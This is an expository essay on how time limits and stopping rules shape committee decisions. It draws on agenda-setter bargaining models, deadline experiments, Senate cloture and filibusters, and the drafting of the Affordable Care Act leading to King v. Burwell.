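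The setter needs far fewer rounds when the members are dividing something. Theorem 6 covers problems in which taking from one member can make everyone else better off. If there are n voters and a proposal needs q votes, where q is less than n, the setter can get everything within n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. Three rounds are enough for any quota up to two-thirds. With seven voters, she needs three rounds if a proposal needs four votes, four rounds if it needs five, and seven rounds if it needs six.

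Suppose three voters hold 30, 20 and 10 dollars and the setter holds 40. With one round, she takes the 30, and the other two voters let her because they lose nothing. With two rounds she also takes the 20, and with three she takes everything. In the three-round case, the voters who began with 30 and 20 support every proposal because they would end up with nothing even if they rejected the first one, since two rounds are enough for her to take all their money.

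This depends on Ali and colleagues' assumption that a voter who is indifferent between two final results always breaks the tie the same way. If voters instead break ties in the setter's favor only in the last two rounds, she can never take the final 10 dollars, however long the session runs. She can't win support by offering the losers a little more, because she would take it back in a later round. In real committees, people who are about to lose everything may well vote no out of spite, so the claim that three rounds are enough seems fragile.

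Unlimited rounds give a much more equal division. In Diermeier and Fong's example, three members, including a setter who also votes, divide ten indivisible dollars. The default gives the setter 3, the second member 3 and the third 4. If the first approved proposal were final, the setter would propose 7, 3 and 0, and the second member would accept because she still gets 3.

If the setter will probably get another chance to propose, the second member should refuse an offer that leaves the third member with nothing. A third member with nothing to lose won't oppose a later proposal that gives the setter all ten dollars. The second member therefore rejects anything that leaves the third with less than $3, so that he has a reason to vote with her later. The result is a split of $4, $3 and $3.

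Diermeier and Fong conclude that open-ended reconsideration can make policy more efficient as well as more equal. By contrast, in Ali and colleagues' model of public projects, a setter who has enough rounds before a known end passes every project, even those that cost more than they are worth, and puts the costs on the voters.

But the more equal result requires the money to come in indivisible units. Diermeier and Fong also mention other equilibria, in which the setter randomises her proposals and eventually gets everything she wants. They argue that these disappear if the legislature must first vote on whether to discuss a policy. An agent who removes the time limit can't assume that the members will protect one another without also assuming something about how they play.

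### Ending the discussion early

A committee can also stop because someone proposes it. Some legislatures finish as soon as any proposal passes. In others, the setter can ask members to adopt the current default and end deliberation. According to Theorem 7, these differences don't matter when the number of rounds is fixed and the setter chooses her proposals as she goes.

In the four-policy example with three rounds, suppose that passing a proposal ends the session. Starting from z, the setter proposes w. The voters accept it because rejecting it would leave two rounds and lead to x. The result is the same as it would be if the session continued after a proposal passed. Every such rule for ending the session lets the setter reach the final policy either directly or gradually.

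The theorem requires that, at each point, the setter can propose all the policies with an immediate end to discussion, or all of them without one. If x were available only without an immediate end and the other three only with one, then starting from z, she would get y however many rounds there were. The theorem also covers only provisions for ending discussion that the setter attaches to her own proposals. A rule that lets other members keep the debate open, or decide when to close it, gives them a power they don't have in this model.

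### A deadline nobody knows

In Diermeier and Fong's model, the session has a small probability of ending for outside reasons after each round. If it continues, the setter may propose again. Ali and colleagues regard this uncertain deadline as a leading interpretation of the unlimited model. The members may be sure that the session will end someday, but they never reach a round that they know is the last.

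Voter 2's decision depends on how likely another round is. Suppose the default is y and she values x at 3, y at 2, z at 1 and w at 0. If she accepts x, the session may end there, or the setter may replace x with w in another round. Under Diermeier and Fong's rules, she accepts x only if the chance of another round is at most one in three. If the chance is higher, she refuses, as she would with unlimited rounds.

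If the members learn early enough when the session will end, the setter has all the power a fixed deadline would have given her. In division problems with a quota of two-thirds or less, three rounds' notice is enough. Ali and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, particularly when proposals and votes are quick.

Their setter therefore wants a deadline, and benefits from inventing one if none exists. They suggest she might create a sense of crisis or attach her proposal to something with a real time limit, such as raising the debt ceiling. An agent who keeps a committee's deadline should perhaps check whether the chair set it, and why.

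Imagining that a committee deliberates for "another month" therefore leaves out whether the members know that month is their last. They can reach a different decision if more months might follow, even if they spend the same number of hours talking.

### If other members can make proposals

In the models so far, only one person can make proposals. Diermeier and Fong argue that this reasonably approximates some institutions, such as committee chairs in Congress, prime ministers in cabinet, and central banks with a strong chairman. It poorly describes a board on which any member can suggest a rule.

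In Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo's 2006 model of pork-barrel spending, members take turns making proposals for a fixed number of rounds, in an order that everyone knows. As Diermeier and Fong summarise the result, the last proposer has nearly dictatorial power if enough members get to make proposals. Adding a round could then transfer most of that power from one member to the next in line. An assistant that imagines a longer meeting would have to decide who proposes last, and that choice might determine the answer.

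The advantage of going last is less reliable when deliberation has no fixed end. Anesi and Seidmann study committees in which several members can propose changes, and discussion stops only when nobody can or will change the default. If nobody is indifferent between policies and there is only one stable set, a chair who makes proposals can do no better than to go last. Otherwise, she may prefer to let somebody else go last. They also find a case in which having the right to make proposals leaves a member worse off.

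Committees like this exist. Anesi and Seidmann cite research from 2006 and 2009 which found that the EU's Council of Ministers reached more than 80% of its decisions without a final vote. Insiders report that the European Central Bank also sets interest rates without a final vote. Such committees seem to stop when discussion stalls, although the Council does use final votes for urgent decisions.

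In their model, an agent that removes both the chair's monopoly and the time limit may also be left with no stable set and no equilibrium in which members follow fixed strategies. This can happen when everyone can propose and majority preferences form a simple cycle, as they do on the records board. If any member of the board can reopen the question indefinitely, the theory doesn't predict where they will settle.

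### What the members know and can promise

A setter who works back from the last round needs to know how every vote would go, including votes that never take place. Voters need the same knowledge to see that supporting a policy they hate will lead to one they like. Real members often misjudge each other. Ali and colleagues leave open what happens when voters look ahead only partly, and suspect that the answer depends on how their foresight is limited. Experiments on stopping rules can test whether people reason back from the last round.

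The voters also can't make binding agreements with each other. Such an agreement would help them in the four-policy example, because all three prefer z to w, and any two could keep z by rejecting every proposal. But Voters 2 and 3 both prefer y to z, so at least one of the two who agreed would want to break the agreement when the setter proposed y in the last round. Ali and colleagues suggest that voting blocs could weaken the setter, but don't work out by how much. An agent who imagines the members of a real board as three isolated voters may give the chair too much power if the members trust each other or expect to work together for years.

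Finally, the members in these models have fixed preferences, and an extra round gives them another vote but no new facts. Any effect of lengthening or removing the limit therefore comes from bargaining. On the actual board, another week might turn up facts that change members' minds. Capturing that would need a model in which members can learn over time.

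## Bargaining and voting experiments that vary the time limit

The setters and voters in those models work out what will happen in the last round and reason backwards from it. Experimenters can check whether people do this by giving them something to divide or vote on and varying the time limit. A time limit might change when people agree without changing what they agree on. If so, an assistant could imagine the board talking for longer and expect the same answer about relatives.

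### Agreement at the last minute

People who bargain against a deadline often settle just before it, which economists call the *deadline effect*. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker documented it in laboratory bargaining in 1988. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, report that changes in the bargaining conditions affect this bunching of agreements far less than they affect other features of the outcome. They also cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day itself. Unions and employers likewise tend to settle just before a contract expires.

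A bargainer may delay so that hers is the last proposal, which gives her the power described in the previous section. *Optimism deadline effect and stochastic deadlines* gives another explanation, that the parties wait because they are too optimistic about their own bargaining power. In that model, the deadline effect disappears if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers arbitrarily often. An assistant that imagines a board whose members don't know when time will run out may therefore have no reason to expect a rush of last-minute concessions.

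The bunching of agreements near a deadline is little evidence that the deadline changes their terms. Two lawyers who settle on the morning of a trial might have settled for the same sum months earlier if the trial had been scheduled then. To test whether a deadline changes the terms, researchers need to give people the same dispute with and without a deadline.

### One proposer, with and without a clock

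In an ordinary ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth used a "reverse" version in which the proposer could keep raising the offer after each rejection. Each pair divided 25 tokens worth five cents each. If the proposer gave up after a rejection, or time ran out, both got nothing.

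In theory, if both players care only about money, a deadline reverses which of them has the advantage. Without a deadline, the responder should hold out for 24 tokens, because after each rejection the proposer would rather add a token than leave with nothing. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer one token, when the responder has no time to demand more.

The researchers recruited 96 people, mostly undergraduates, who each played 25 games with changing partners. Everyone could see a clock, but it ended the game only for those with a deadline.

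| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's average share when the pair agreed | 13.34 | 11.48 | 10.52 |
| Games that ended in agreement | 262 of 300 | 359 of 450 | 351 of 450 |
| Agreements in the first 40 seconds | 42% | 15.3% | 7.1% |

The deadline changed both when pairs agreed and what they agreed to. With a one-minute limit, 87.5% of agreements came in the last 10 seconds, and with a three-minute limit, 75.6% came in the last 20 seconds. Pairs with three minutes also settled later on average than pairs with no time limit. Proposers caused most of this delay, since responders usually accepted within a few seconds of the final offer.

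The shares moved in the direction the theory predicts, but a deadline lowered responders' shares by only two or three tokens instead of the predicted 23. One reason is that proposers without a deadline sometimes did end the game after a rejection. They did so 25 of the 128 times a responder rejected an offer of 13. At that rate, a responder who rejected 13 in the hope of getting 14 would earn only about 11 on average, so she did better to accept.

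The theory also predicts the same division whether the limit is one minute or three, because the proposer can wait until the last second in either case. But responders got about one more token with three minutes, perhaps because more of those pairs settled early, before the proposer could use the deadline against the responder.

So extending the deadline hurt the proposer slightly, and removing it hurt her more. In the model legislature, an extra round could never hurt the agenda setter. The results differ because the agenda setter can replace a policy that has already passed, while the proposer in this game can only raise her offer and must stop once the responder accepts.

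Gneezy and colleagues then had 63 other people play a version with two responders, in which the proposer could abandon the first and turn to the second. Almost every game ended in agreement. The average accepted offer was 10.60 tokens without a deadline and 8.45 with a three-minute deadline. By the last five games, the average with the deadline had fallen to 7.07, so proposers got better at exploiting the deadline with experience. In the version with one responder, the deadline's effect stayed about the same.

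### When both sides can make offers

An experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey in 2014 and 2015 gave both bargainers the right to make offers and send messages. The 360 students played department heads who had to divide a salary budget in pairs, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. They first took a general knowledge quiz, then learned that in the past the better performer in a pair had received 14,000 points and the other 7,000. A die roll set the new budget at 15,000 or 27,000 points, so the old amounts did not add up to it. The better performer could claim two-thirds by precedent, while the other could argue for half.

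Four of 89 pairs (4%) failed to agree when they had ten minutes to bargain. With 90 seconds, 22 of 70 pairs (31%) failed, and in a smaller group with 45 seconds, 38% failed.

The pairs with 90 seconds exchanged 5.2 proposals on average, compared with 11.5 for pairs with ten minutes. First offers were about as far apart under both limits, and the pairs who agreed made similar concessions. The deadline effect was stronger under the shorter limit, with 73% of agreements coming in the last tenth of the time, compared with 41% under the ten-minute limit.

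Among pairs that agreed, the better performer received 59% of the budget on average with ten minutes and 60% with 90 seconds. Equal splits were less likely under the shorter limit, although the statistical evidence for this was fairly weak before the researchers adjusted for characteristics of the pairs. Two-thirds splits did not become reliably more common. The time limit therefore strongly affected whether pairs agreed, clearly affected when they agreed, and had at most a modest effect on the terms.

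Even the modest effect is hard to interpret because the average excludes pairs that failed to agree. Suppose some of the weaker performers always insist on half, and their partners take several minutes to give in. A short deadline will prevent many of those deals, making equal splits rarer among the remaining agreements even though nobody has changed what they would accept.

A committee's failure to agree is also an outcome, since the records board would then fall back on last year's instructions. An assistant that gives the imagined board more time could change whether the members reach a compromise, though it might not change which one they would reach.

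Other experiments suggest that more time doesn't always help people agree. In a 1998 review by Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, most studies found that time pressure made bargainers concede and cooperate more. Alberti and colleagues found in 2017 that longer time horizons led to more disagreement, because people conceded less. The Bilkent students may have found it harder to give way quickly because they had two competing ideas of what was fair.

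### Three ways for a committee to stop

Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues compared three stopping rules in *Stopping rules for majority voting* (2018), using 49 groups of five people at the University of Georgia. They repeated a 1978 experiment by Fiorina and Plott, in which a group chooses a point on a two-dimensional map. Each member has a favourite point and earns more if the group finishes near it. In every round, the computer picked a member at random to make a proposal, and the group chose by majority vote between that proposal and its current point. Members couldn't talk to each other.

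In the first version, Player A's favourite point was the *core*, meaning that a majority would never move away from it once the group reached it. Player E's favourite was far away, at a distance of about 131 units. Some groups continued until a majority voted to adjourn, others had a 15-minute timer, and in the rest Player E alone decided when to stop. The researchers call E the chair, but E had no special right to make proposals. The experiment therefore isolates control over when deliberation ends, which the agenda-setter models leave out.

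| Averages, first version | Vote to adjourn | 15-minute timer | Player E decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final distance from A's favourite | 7.7 | 22.6 | 52.7 |
| Final distance from E's favourite | 134.9 | 131.7 | 80.0 |
| Rounds | 7.8 | 11.7 | 32 |
| Minutes | 9.9 | 16.3 | 22.1 |

One unusual group accounts for most of the average distance from A among groups with a timer. Without it, that average is 4.4 units, so groups with a timer and groups that voted to adjourn finished in nearly the same place on average. Giving Player E control over the ending changed the outcome much more. The payoff formula gave E about $1.55 for an outcome 135 units from E's favourite and $4.20 for one 80 units away, out of a possible $18.

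Player E had an advantage because the group couldn't finish without E's consent, not because E could make the others wait. Dougherty and colleagues found no sign that chairs who continued for longer got better results, and one chair kept a group voting for 98 rounds. In another group, Player E passed a proposal she liked in the first round but chose to continue. The next proposal moved the group close to A's favourite, and E spent dozens of rounds trying unsuccessfully to bring it back. The experimenters had to stop four of the chair-controlled groups.

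An assistant that imagines a longer meeting should ask who can end it. If the chair can close the discussion as soon as she gets a result she likes, that power may matter more than an extra hour.

The second version moved A's favourite slightly, so that for every point there was another that a majority preferred. Groups still finished near the old core, on average 16.1 units away with a vote to adjourn and 11.2 with a timer. Groups under Player E's control finished an average of 108.2 units from E's favourite, although theory predicted they would now finish exactly there. Groups don't necessarily move far in practice, even when a majority can always find a point it prefers. This is only mildly reassuring for the records board, whose members must choose among three distinct rules and can't settle on a point close to all of them.

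The similarity between the vote and the timer is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because each condition had only eight or nine groups. In the first version, groups that could vote to adjourn took about ten minutes on average, so a 15-minute limit probably didn't put much pressure on the timed groups. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if the board had five minutes left, or if one person made all the proposals.

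### The player who waited

The timer did let members use the backward reasoning that the models assume. The computer picked a member to propose, and he could take as long as he liked. In theory, the first proposer should wait until time has almost run out and then propose his own favourite point. A majority should accept, because the starting point was even worse for them.

Only one of the 17 timed groups had a member who tried this. Player E's proposal would have earned him the full $18 and given Players A, B and C at least 32 points (about 58 cents) more than the starting point. But A, C and D voted against it, and the group ended where it had begun. A found the idea of letting E win this way "utterly repulsive". This was the unusual group that raised the timed groups' average.

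This vote is a problem for the prediction that a setter with enough rounds can take everything from the voters. People may reject a result because of how somebody obtained it. However, 58 cents is little to give up for revenge, and a board member might tolerate the chair's tactics if the alternative were a year of dangerous instructions. Anger can also fade. Grimm and Mengel found in 2011 that people accepted more low ultimatum offers when they had to wait about ten minutes before answering. An imagined overnight extension could therefore change the vote even if nobody learned anything new.

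### How bad it is to miss the deadline

In a theoretical model of bargaining by the economists William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz, a worse outcome after the deadline leads to more agreement. The experiments above don't test this directly, because none of them varied what people got if they failed to agree. They do show that the prospect of a bad outcome doesn't guarantee agreement, since almost a third of the Bilkent pairs with 90 seconds failed to agree even though that left them with nothing.

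Fuchs and Skrzypacz's model gives another reason to distinguish lengthening the records board's deadline from renewing its session. If a renewed session fails, the members lose only a rule about relatives, because Friday's text is already in place. In the model, this milder outcome makes agreement less likely. A member who cares strongly about relatives can hold out the following week at much less risk to everything else.

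### From minutes to months

The rush before a deadline seems to occur over very different lengths of time, from lawsuits approaching a trial date to the Bilkent pairs, who had seconds. In *Last-Minute Bidding And The Rules For Ending Second-Price Auctions*, Roth and Ockenfels (2002) found a very similar pattern in the timing of bidders' last bids in online auctions, and it looked much the same at different time scales. They attribute late bidding to several causes, an important one being the rules for ending an auction. So it's reasonable to expect many committees to leave decisions until the end of a session, even if the session lasts a year.

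There is less reason to expect the effects on terms to carry over. The participants were mostly students who played for small amounts and didn't have to work together afterwards. In the reverse ultimatum game, the deadline cost responders less than 15 cents on average. The Bilkent experiment involved more money, and average earnings would have covered a week of lunches, but a board member may have a job or a strongly held principle at stake, or may owe a colleague a favour.

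Committee members usually have more practice with deadlines too, and practice can strengthen or weaken a deadline's effect. It strengthened the effect in the reverse ultimatum game with two responders. In an ordinary ultimatum game, Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003) found that responders rejected about 60% of offers under time pressure and 20% without it, but this difference disappeared when people played repeatedly.

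The length of a time limit probably matters less than how much of the dispute people can work through within it. Ten minutes was enough for nearly all the Bilkent pairs to divide one budget. It might be far too short for seven people writing a year's instructions, while a month could be more than enough. An assistant using these results should compare the time the board had with the time it needed to work through its disagreement, though the assistant may not know how much time was needed.

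Laboratory deadlines are also firmer than many real ones. *WNBA and Players Agree to Push Back CBA Deadline to January* (Front Office Sports, 2025) reports that the women's basketball league and its players' union extended their labour contract for a second time, minutes before the first extension was due to expire, while their dispute continued. Negotiators who expect an extension have less reason to make a painful concession on the final night. If the real board has often moved its Friday deadline, an assistant that keeps the time rule should imagine members who know it might move again.

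## The US Senate's cloture rule and the Affordable Care Act

Debate on most bills in the US Senate has no time limit until enough senators vote for one, whereas a laboratory clock stops everyone at the same moment. Opponents of a bill can therefore delay the final vote by refusing to let the debate end. This tactic is called a *filibuster*, and senators usually respond to it with cloture, the vote to limit debate.

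Unlimited time would weaken some Senate filibusters and make others impossible to outlast. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which reorganised American health insurance, is a good case for asking what extra time would have done, because its supporters had just enough votes for cloture and lost one before they had finished revising the text.

### How senators end a debate

Sixteen senators start the process by presenting a motion to end debate, known as a cloture motion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate usually can't vote on it until the second day of session after that. The motion usually needs 60 votes, three-fifths of all senators and not just those present, so being absent helps the filibuster as much as voting against cloture. If the motion succeeds, the Senate can spend at most 30 more hours on the matter.

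Most contested bills need at least two rounds of this, one to end debate on whether to take up the bill and another to end debate on the bill itself (Fong, 2023, *Anticipating the Consequences of Filibuster Reforms*). Fong calculates that opponents who use every available delay can make a single bill take 11 days of session, even if 60 senators want it to pass. The Senate often agrees on a timetable by unanimous consent instead, though any one senator can refuse. The Congressional Research Service (2017) describes a faster first round for motions with enough signatures from both parties, in which the vote comes a day earlier and the 30 hours don't apply.

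Cloture on nominations needs only a simple majority. Cloture on a change to the Senate's standing rules needs two-thirds of the senators voting, but a majority can avoid that requirement by voting to set a new precedent, which is how senators removed the 60-vote threshold for nominations.

In early December 2026, ending debate on legislation still required 60 votes. Cole's *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster* reports that President Trump had pressed Senate Republicans to abolish that threshold and that their leader, John Thune, had refused. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. RedState's *DOJ Veteran Calls Schumer's Bluff on Ending the Filibuster* (2026), a partisan account, reports that their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said on 1 December that his caucus would discuss ending the filibuster. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?*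 (2026) reports that Democrats are weighing five approaches, but that internal divisions and the president's veto could delay the effect of even a sweeping change until 2029.

Anyone who imagines this Senate deliberating for a few more months "under its own procedures" would have to decide whether the senators also change those procedures.

### Delay when floor time is scarce

Opponents with fewer than 41 votes can't stop a bill, but they can slow it down. *Limited Obstruction* (Fong and Krehbiel 2018) shows that this gives them considerable influence when time is short. In its model, a majority leader can pass any bill she brings to the floor but doesn't have time for all of them, and her opponent can only choose how long each one takes. He can therefore steer her away from the bills he hates by letting the ones he merely dislikes pass quickly.

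Fong gives an example with four bills, A to D, and 46 days of session. The minority can stretch debate on any bill to 23 days, a figure he takes from a proposed rule under which the cloture threshold would fall as debate went on. If the minority delays everything, the majority passes its two favourites, A and B. But the minority can offer to let C and D through in 11 days each. The majority then passes A, C and D in 45 days and drops B. The majority's payoff rises from 17 to 18, and the minority's loss falls from 22 to 20.

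The deal depends on the shortage of time. With 92 days, whatever the minority threatened, the majority could pass all four bills at 23 days each and would have no reason to give up B. The deal also depends on the minority keeping its promise. In the Senate, a unanimous consent agreement can bind both sides, because changing it requires everyone's consent.

Suppose a majority wants to pass 20 contested bills and the Senate meets for eight hours a day. A bill delayed for the full 11 days takes 88 hours of floor time.

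| Floor hours available | Bills passed if opponents have 40 votes or fewer | Bills passed if opponents have 41 or more and never yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 13 | 0 |
| 1,760 | 20 | 0 |
| No limit | 20 | 0 |

In the middle column, extra hours help the majority until it has passed everything it wants, after which delay no longer takes time from other business. In the right-hand column, extra hours don't help at all.

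Real majorities have faced the kind of shortage in the first row. Fong and Krehbiel report that the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reform act each took about a month of floor time. The New START arms treaty took only a few days, although most Republicans opposed it. Opponents had also filibustered some uncontroversial bills that eventually passed almost unanimously. This pattern, which disagreement alone doesn't explain, makes sense if opponents delay one bill partly to keep others off the floor.

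### Filibusters as contests of endurance

Fong describes two ways a filibuster can succeed when its supporters hold at least 41 seats. The two-year Congress may end, which kills the bill, or the majority may give up because it wants the floor for other business. If the session never ended and floor time were plentiful, the first couldn't happen and the second would be much less likely, but the majority would still lack the votes for cloture. The bill might then stay on the floor indefinitely while the existing law remained in force.

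Whether one side gives in depends on how much each side loses by continuing. *The Filibuster as a War of Attrition* (Dion, Boehmke and colleagues, 2016) models a contest in which neither side knows how long the other is willing to fight. Fong calls a side strong if it gains from the fight, perhaps because its voters admire it, and weak if it loses more than it gains by continuing. A weak side may bluff for a while before it quits. When both sides are strong, the contest "continues indefinitely", according to *A duration estimator for a continuous time war of attrition game* (Boehmke, Dion and Shipan).

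Unlimited floor time strengthens the majority, because a filibuster mainly hurts it by taking up time it could use to pass other bills. Unlimited time doesn't necessarily weaken the minority, because filibustering takes little effort under the present rules. One objector can hold the floor while the others go home, but the majority has to keep about fifty senators nearby because the objector can suspend business whenever too few are present. Under these rules, the likely result is a standoff, though a patient majority would have a better chance of outlasting the objectors if they had to keep talking.

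An assistant that imagines an endless debate has to decide whether the people in it get tired or have other reasons to stop. Real senators miss their families, want to campaign, and care about their reputations. *The Reputation Politics of the Filibuster* (2023) models filibusters as costly signals to each party's core voters. If the imagined committee's members have no families or voters, they can object forever without giving anything up.

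Even after adding those costs, the assistant may not be able to predict who yields. In *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) show that such contests generally have a continuum of equilibria, some of which differ in how aggressively each side plays. The same preferences and costs can therefore fit several outcomes.

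Fong argues that making filibusters harder to sustain would probably lead to more of them on the floor. At present a weak majority doesn't bring up a bill it expects the minority to block. If the minority might be weak as well, the majority has more reason to bring the bill up, and the minority has more reason to test the majority's resolve with a filibuster. Dion and colleagues also use their model to explain why filibustering increased after the Senate made cloture easier.

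There is limited evidence about how long senators would hold out, because they seldom test one another this way. The Monkey Cage's *Well How Did We Get Here* (2009) argues that filibustering became routine when senators started responding with cloture instead of waiting for the objectors to tire. But Dion and colleagues find that filibusters still convey information about how much each side is willing to fight. Their statistical test looks for the mixture of durations the model predicts.

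The power to keep a debate open also doesn't seem to produce much more debate. Fu and Howell (2023), in *The Filibuster and Legislative Discussion*, mostly found that the filibuster had no effect on how much members of Congress discussed legislation. Where they did find a difference, a stronger filibuster nearly always went with fewer floor speeches. This weakens the case for removing a time limit so that members will hear better arguments.

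Suppose the records board needed five of its seven votes to end a debate. The three members who most want to refuse relatives could then keep the question open. With Friday's deadline in place, blocking the whole text would leave them with last year's instructions, which they might dislike for other reasons. Without the deadline, they could keep blocking while staff continued to refuse relatives, and they would get the result they wanted without persuading anyone.

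### How the Affordable Care Act got its text

The House of Representatives passed its health bill in November 2009. In the Senate, Republicans forced Democrats to invoke cloture at nearly every opportunity and, as Fong and Krehbiel describe, insisted on the full 30 hours each time. The Senate passed its bill on 24 December by 60 votes to 39. All 60 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it, and leaders needed every one of them.

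That gave each of them considerable bargaining power. The House bill included a government-run insurance plan that would compete with private insurers, but Senate leaders dropped it from their bill to win over Joe Lieberman, an independent. Ben Nelson of Nebraska held out until leaders agreed to restrictions on abortion coverage and extra Medicaid money for his state.

Leaders of the two chambers then began to negotiate a combined text, which both would have to pass. On 19 January 2010, Scott Brown, a Republican, won the special election for the Massachusetts seat that Edward Kennedy had held until his death. Brown's win would leave Democrats with 59 votes, so Republicans would be able to block any revised bill that came back to the Senate under the ordinary rules.

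The House instead adopted the Senate's December text unchanged on 21 March, by 219 votes to 212, and the president signed it two days later. Congress made agreed changes in a separate bill under *budget reconciliation*, a procedure for budgetary measures that limits debate and needs only a simple majority. The Senate passed that bill on 25 March by 56 votes to 43. The House approved the final version the same day, and the president signed it on 30 March.

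The Act's main text, including the wording on tax credits that later reached the Supreme Court, passed the Senate with 60 votes before the reconciliation bill did. Short accounts sometimes confuse the two bills. For example, Fong and Krehbiel state in a footnote that the Act itself passed the Senate through reconciliation.

The Democrats' deadline came from a change in the Senate's membership rather than a rule of debate. They had reached 60 votes only after one senator switched parties and another took his seat months late. An assistant that imagines the December Senate deliberating for another month therefore has to choose between keeping the December members and using those who actually sat by February, when the Democrats no longer had the votes to revise the bill.

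### "Established by the State"

The Act stopped insurers from turning people away or charging them more because of their health. Several states had tried similar rules in the 1990s and found that people waited until they were ill to buy insurance, which raised premiums and drove insurers out. To prevent this, the Act also required most people to have insurance and offered many of them tax credits to help pay for it. Each state could create an exchange, or marketplace, where people would buy insurance. If a state did not, the federal government would establish "such Exchange" in its place.

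The tax credits were for people who enrolled through "an Exchange established by the State". By 2015 only 16 states and the District of Columbia had set up their own exchanges. Four people in Virginia, which had a federal exchange, argued that these words excluded them from the credits. They did not want to buy insurance, and without the credits its cost would have exempted them from the requirement to buy it. Their case reached the Supreme Court as *King v. Burwell* (2015). A victory for them would have affected five or six million people in 34 states.

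The Court ruled against them by six to three. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that their plain-meaning arguments were strong, but he found the phrase ambiguous when read with the rest of the Act. The words "such Exchange" suggested that federal and state exchanges should be the same. Another section required all exchanges to publicise the credits, which would be odd if the federal ones offered none. Above all, withholding the credits could push insurance markets into the collapse that Congress had designed the Act to avoid.

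Roberts also complained in his *King v. Burwell* opinion that Congress wrote key parts of the Act behind closed doors and used reconciliation for much of it, which limited debate and amendment. He thought the Act therefore lacked the "care and deliberation" one might expect of such an important law. As an example of the poor drafting, which the Atlanta Journal-Constitution quoted, he pointed out that the Act has three sections numbered 1563.

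Justice Scalia dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He thought the law's words were clear and that the Court "rewrites the law to make tax credits available everywhere", as quoted in The Health Care Blog's *King vs Burwell Supreme Court Backs Federal Health Law Subsidy* (2015). He thought haste was no excuse, because courts must obey a law that Congress passed without deliberation just as they must obey one it studied for years.

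Roberts asked which reading would let the rest of the Act work. A judge practising imaginative reconstruction might instead have tried to work out how an extra vote on federal exchanges would have gone. Roberts's approach is easier to defend but, like Posner's appeal to a statute's purpose, it would have been little help with a question that divided the majority, such as whether to include the government-run plan.

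### What another month might have changed

People disagreed about how the disputed words got into the Act. The challengers argued that Congress had limited the credits on purpose, to push states to create exchanges. The government argued that Congress had meant to treat both kinds of exchange alike. *The Law and Rules of King Final Edition* (2015), a blog opinion piece, blames a mistake by congressional staff who were hurriedly combining complicated and contradictory provisions in late 2009. Its account is plausible but is weak evidence of what happened.

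If the wording was a slip, someone could have corrected it in minutes. An assistant could then keep the December time limit and suppose that a staff member spotted the problem before the vote, without imagining a longer session. The three sections numbered 1563 are a clearer example of a slip, because nobody had a reason to give them the same number.

More time would not have guaranteed the correction, though, since someone would still have had to review the wording. Because the provision was budgetary, Congress could have clarified it by simple majority in the March reconciliation bill, which changed other parts of the same tax-credit section but left these words alone. Perhaps nobody noticed the problem, or those who did thought the meaning was obvious.

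If Congress limited the credits on purpose, the statute had no gap to repair. Further debate might have led Congress to state the limit more clearly, which would have contradicted Roberts's reading. It might also have led Congress to drop the limit, but that would have been a change of policy.

A longer negotiation between the two chambers would have reopened the bill's substance as well as its wording. The House bill had a single national exchange, unless a state chose to run its own, so negotiators might have replaced the Senate's exchanges. House members could have asked again for the government-run plan, which Lieberman might still have refused to support. The concessions Nelson had won would also have been open to challenge. The March bill did remove Nebraska's special Medicaid funding, when Democrats no longer needed his vote for cloture.

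A committee with extra time can fix errors that nobody wanted, but it can also undo compromises that someone insisted on. Anyone asking what Congress would have written with another month therefore can't assume that only the errors would have changed.

### What drafters say about unclear laws

It would help to know how often unclear text comes from haste and how often from disagreement. In 2011 and 2012, Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 congressional staff with drafting responsibilities for *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*. The staff came from both parties and both chambers, and all answered the same 171 questions.

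| Reason for unclear text | Share of drafters who named it |
|---|---|
| Need for consensus | 99% |
| Complexity of the issue | 93% |
| Lack of time | 92% |
| Desire to leave the decision to an agency | 91% |

Nearly everyone recognised all four reasons, so the survey can't rank them by how often they occur. A drafter who ran short of time once in twenty years and one who ran short every week could give the same answer, so the percentages don't mean that 92% of unclear provisions result from haste. They do show that the people who write federal laws are familiar with both haste and deliberate vagueness, and a single provision can involve both. Staff who can't agree on a precise phrase with an hour left may settle for a vague one that they would have replaced given another week.

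Other answers in the survey better indicate which gaps Congress means to leave. Almost all the drafters (99%) said they intend agencies to fill gaps about the details of implementation, but only 28% said so about major policy questions. Many felt Congress ought to settle the major questions itself, though some admitted it can't always reach agreement. A gap on a major question is therefore less likely to mean that Congress wants the agency to use its own judgement. It may be an oversight or the result of an unresolved disagreement.

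The challengers in King argued that the words "established by the State" would be superfluous if federal exchanges counted too. But the drafters Gluck and Bressman interviewed said they generally don't follow the rule against superfluous words, and sometimes add redundant ones to satisfy political interests. Different committees also write different parts of a law, which makes consistent wording less likely. This evidence supports Roberts's caution about relying too heavily on one phrase, but interviews about general practice can't reveal what the drafters of this phrase meant.

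Manning (2015) finds the survey illuminating but argues that it doesn't overcome longstanding scepticism about finding a legislature's intentions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), laws are often general on purpose because they have to cover whole categories of conduct. In such cases, a longer deliberation might leave the text just as general.

A commentary on SCOTUSblog also objected to the King ruling on the grounds that judges who repair badly written laws encourage Congress to write more of them. In the survey, 58% of drafters said that a related practice played a role in their work: courts at the time generally deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. For some drafters this was a reason to write more precisely, and most did not treat it as a reason to leave something unclear. Expecting someone else to fill the gaps may therefore encourage carelessness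 less than the commentary suggested. However, drafters may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they were careless because they expected a court to fix their mistakes.

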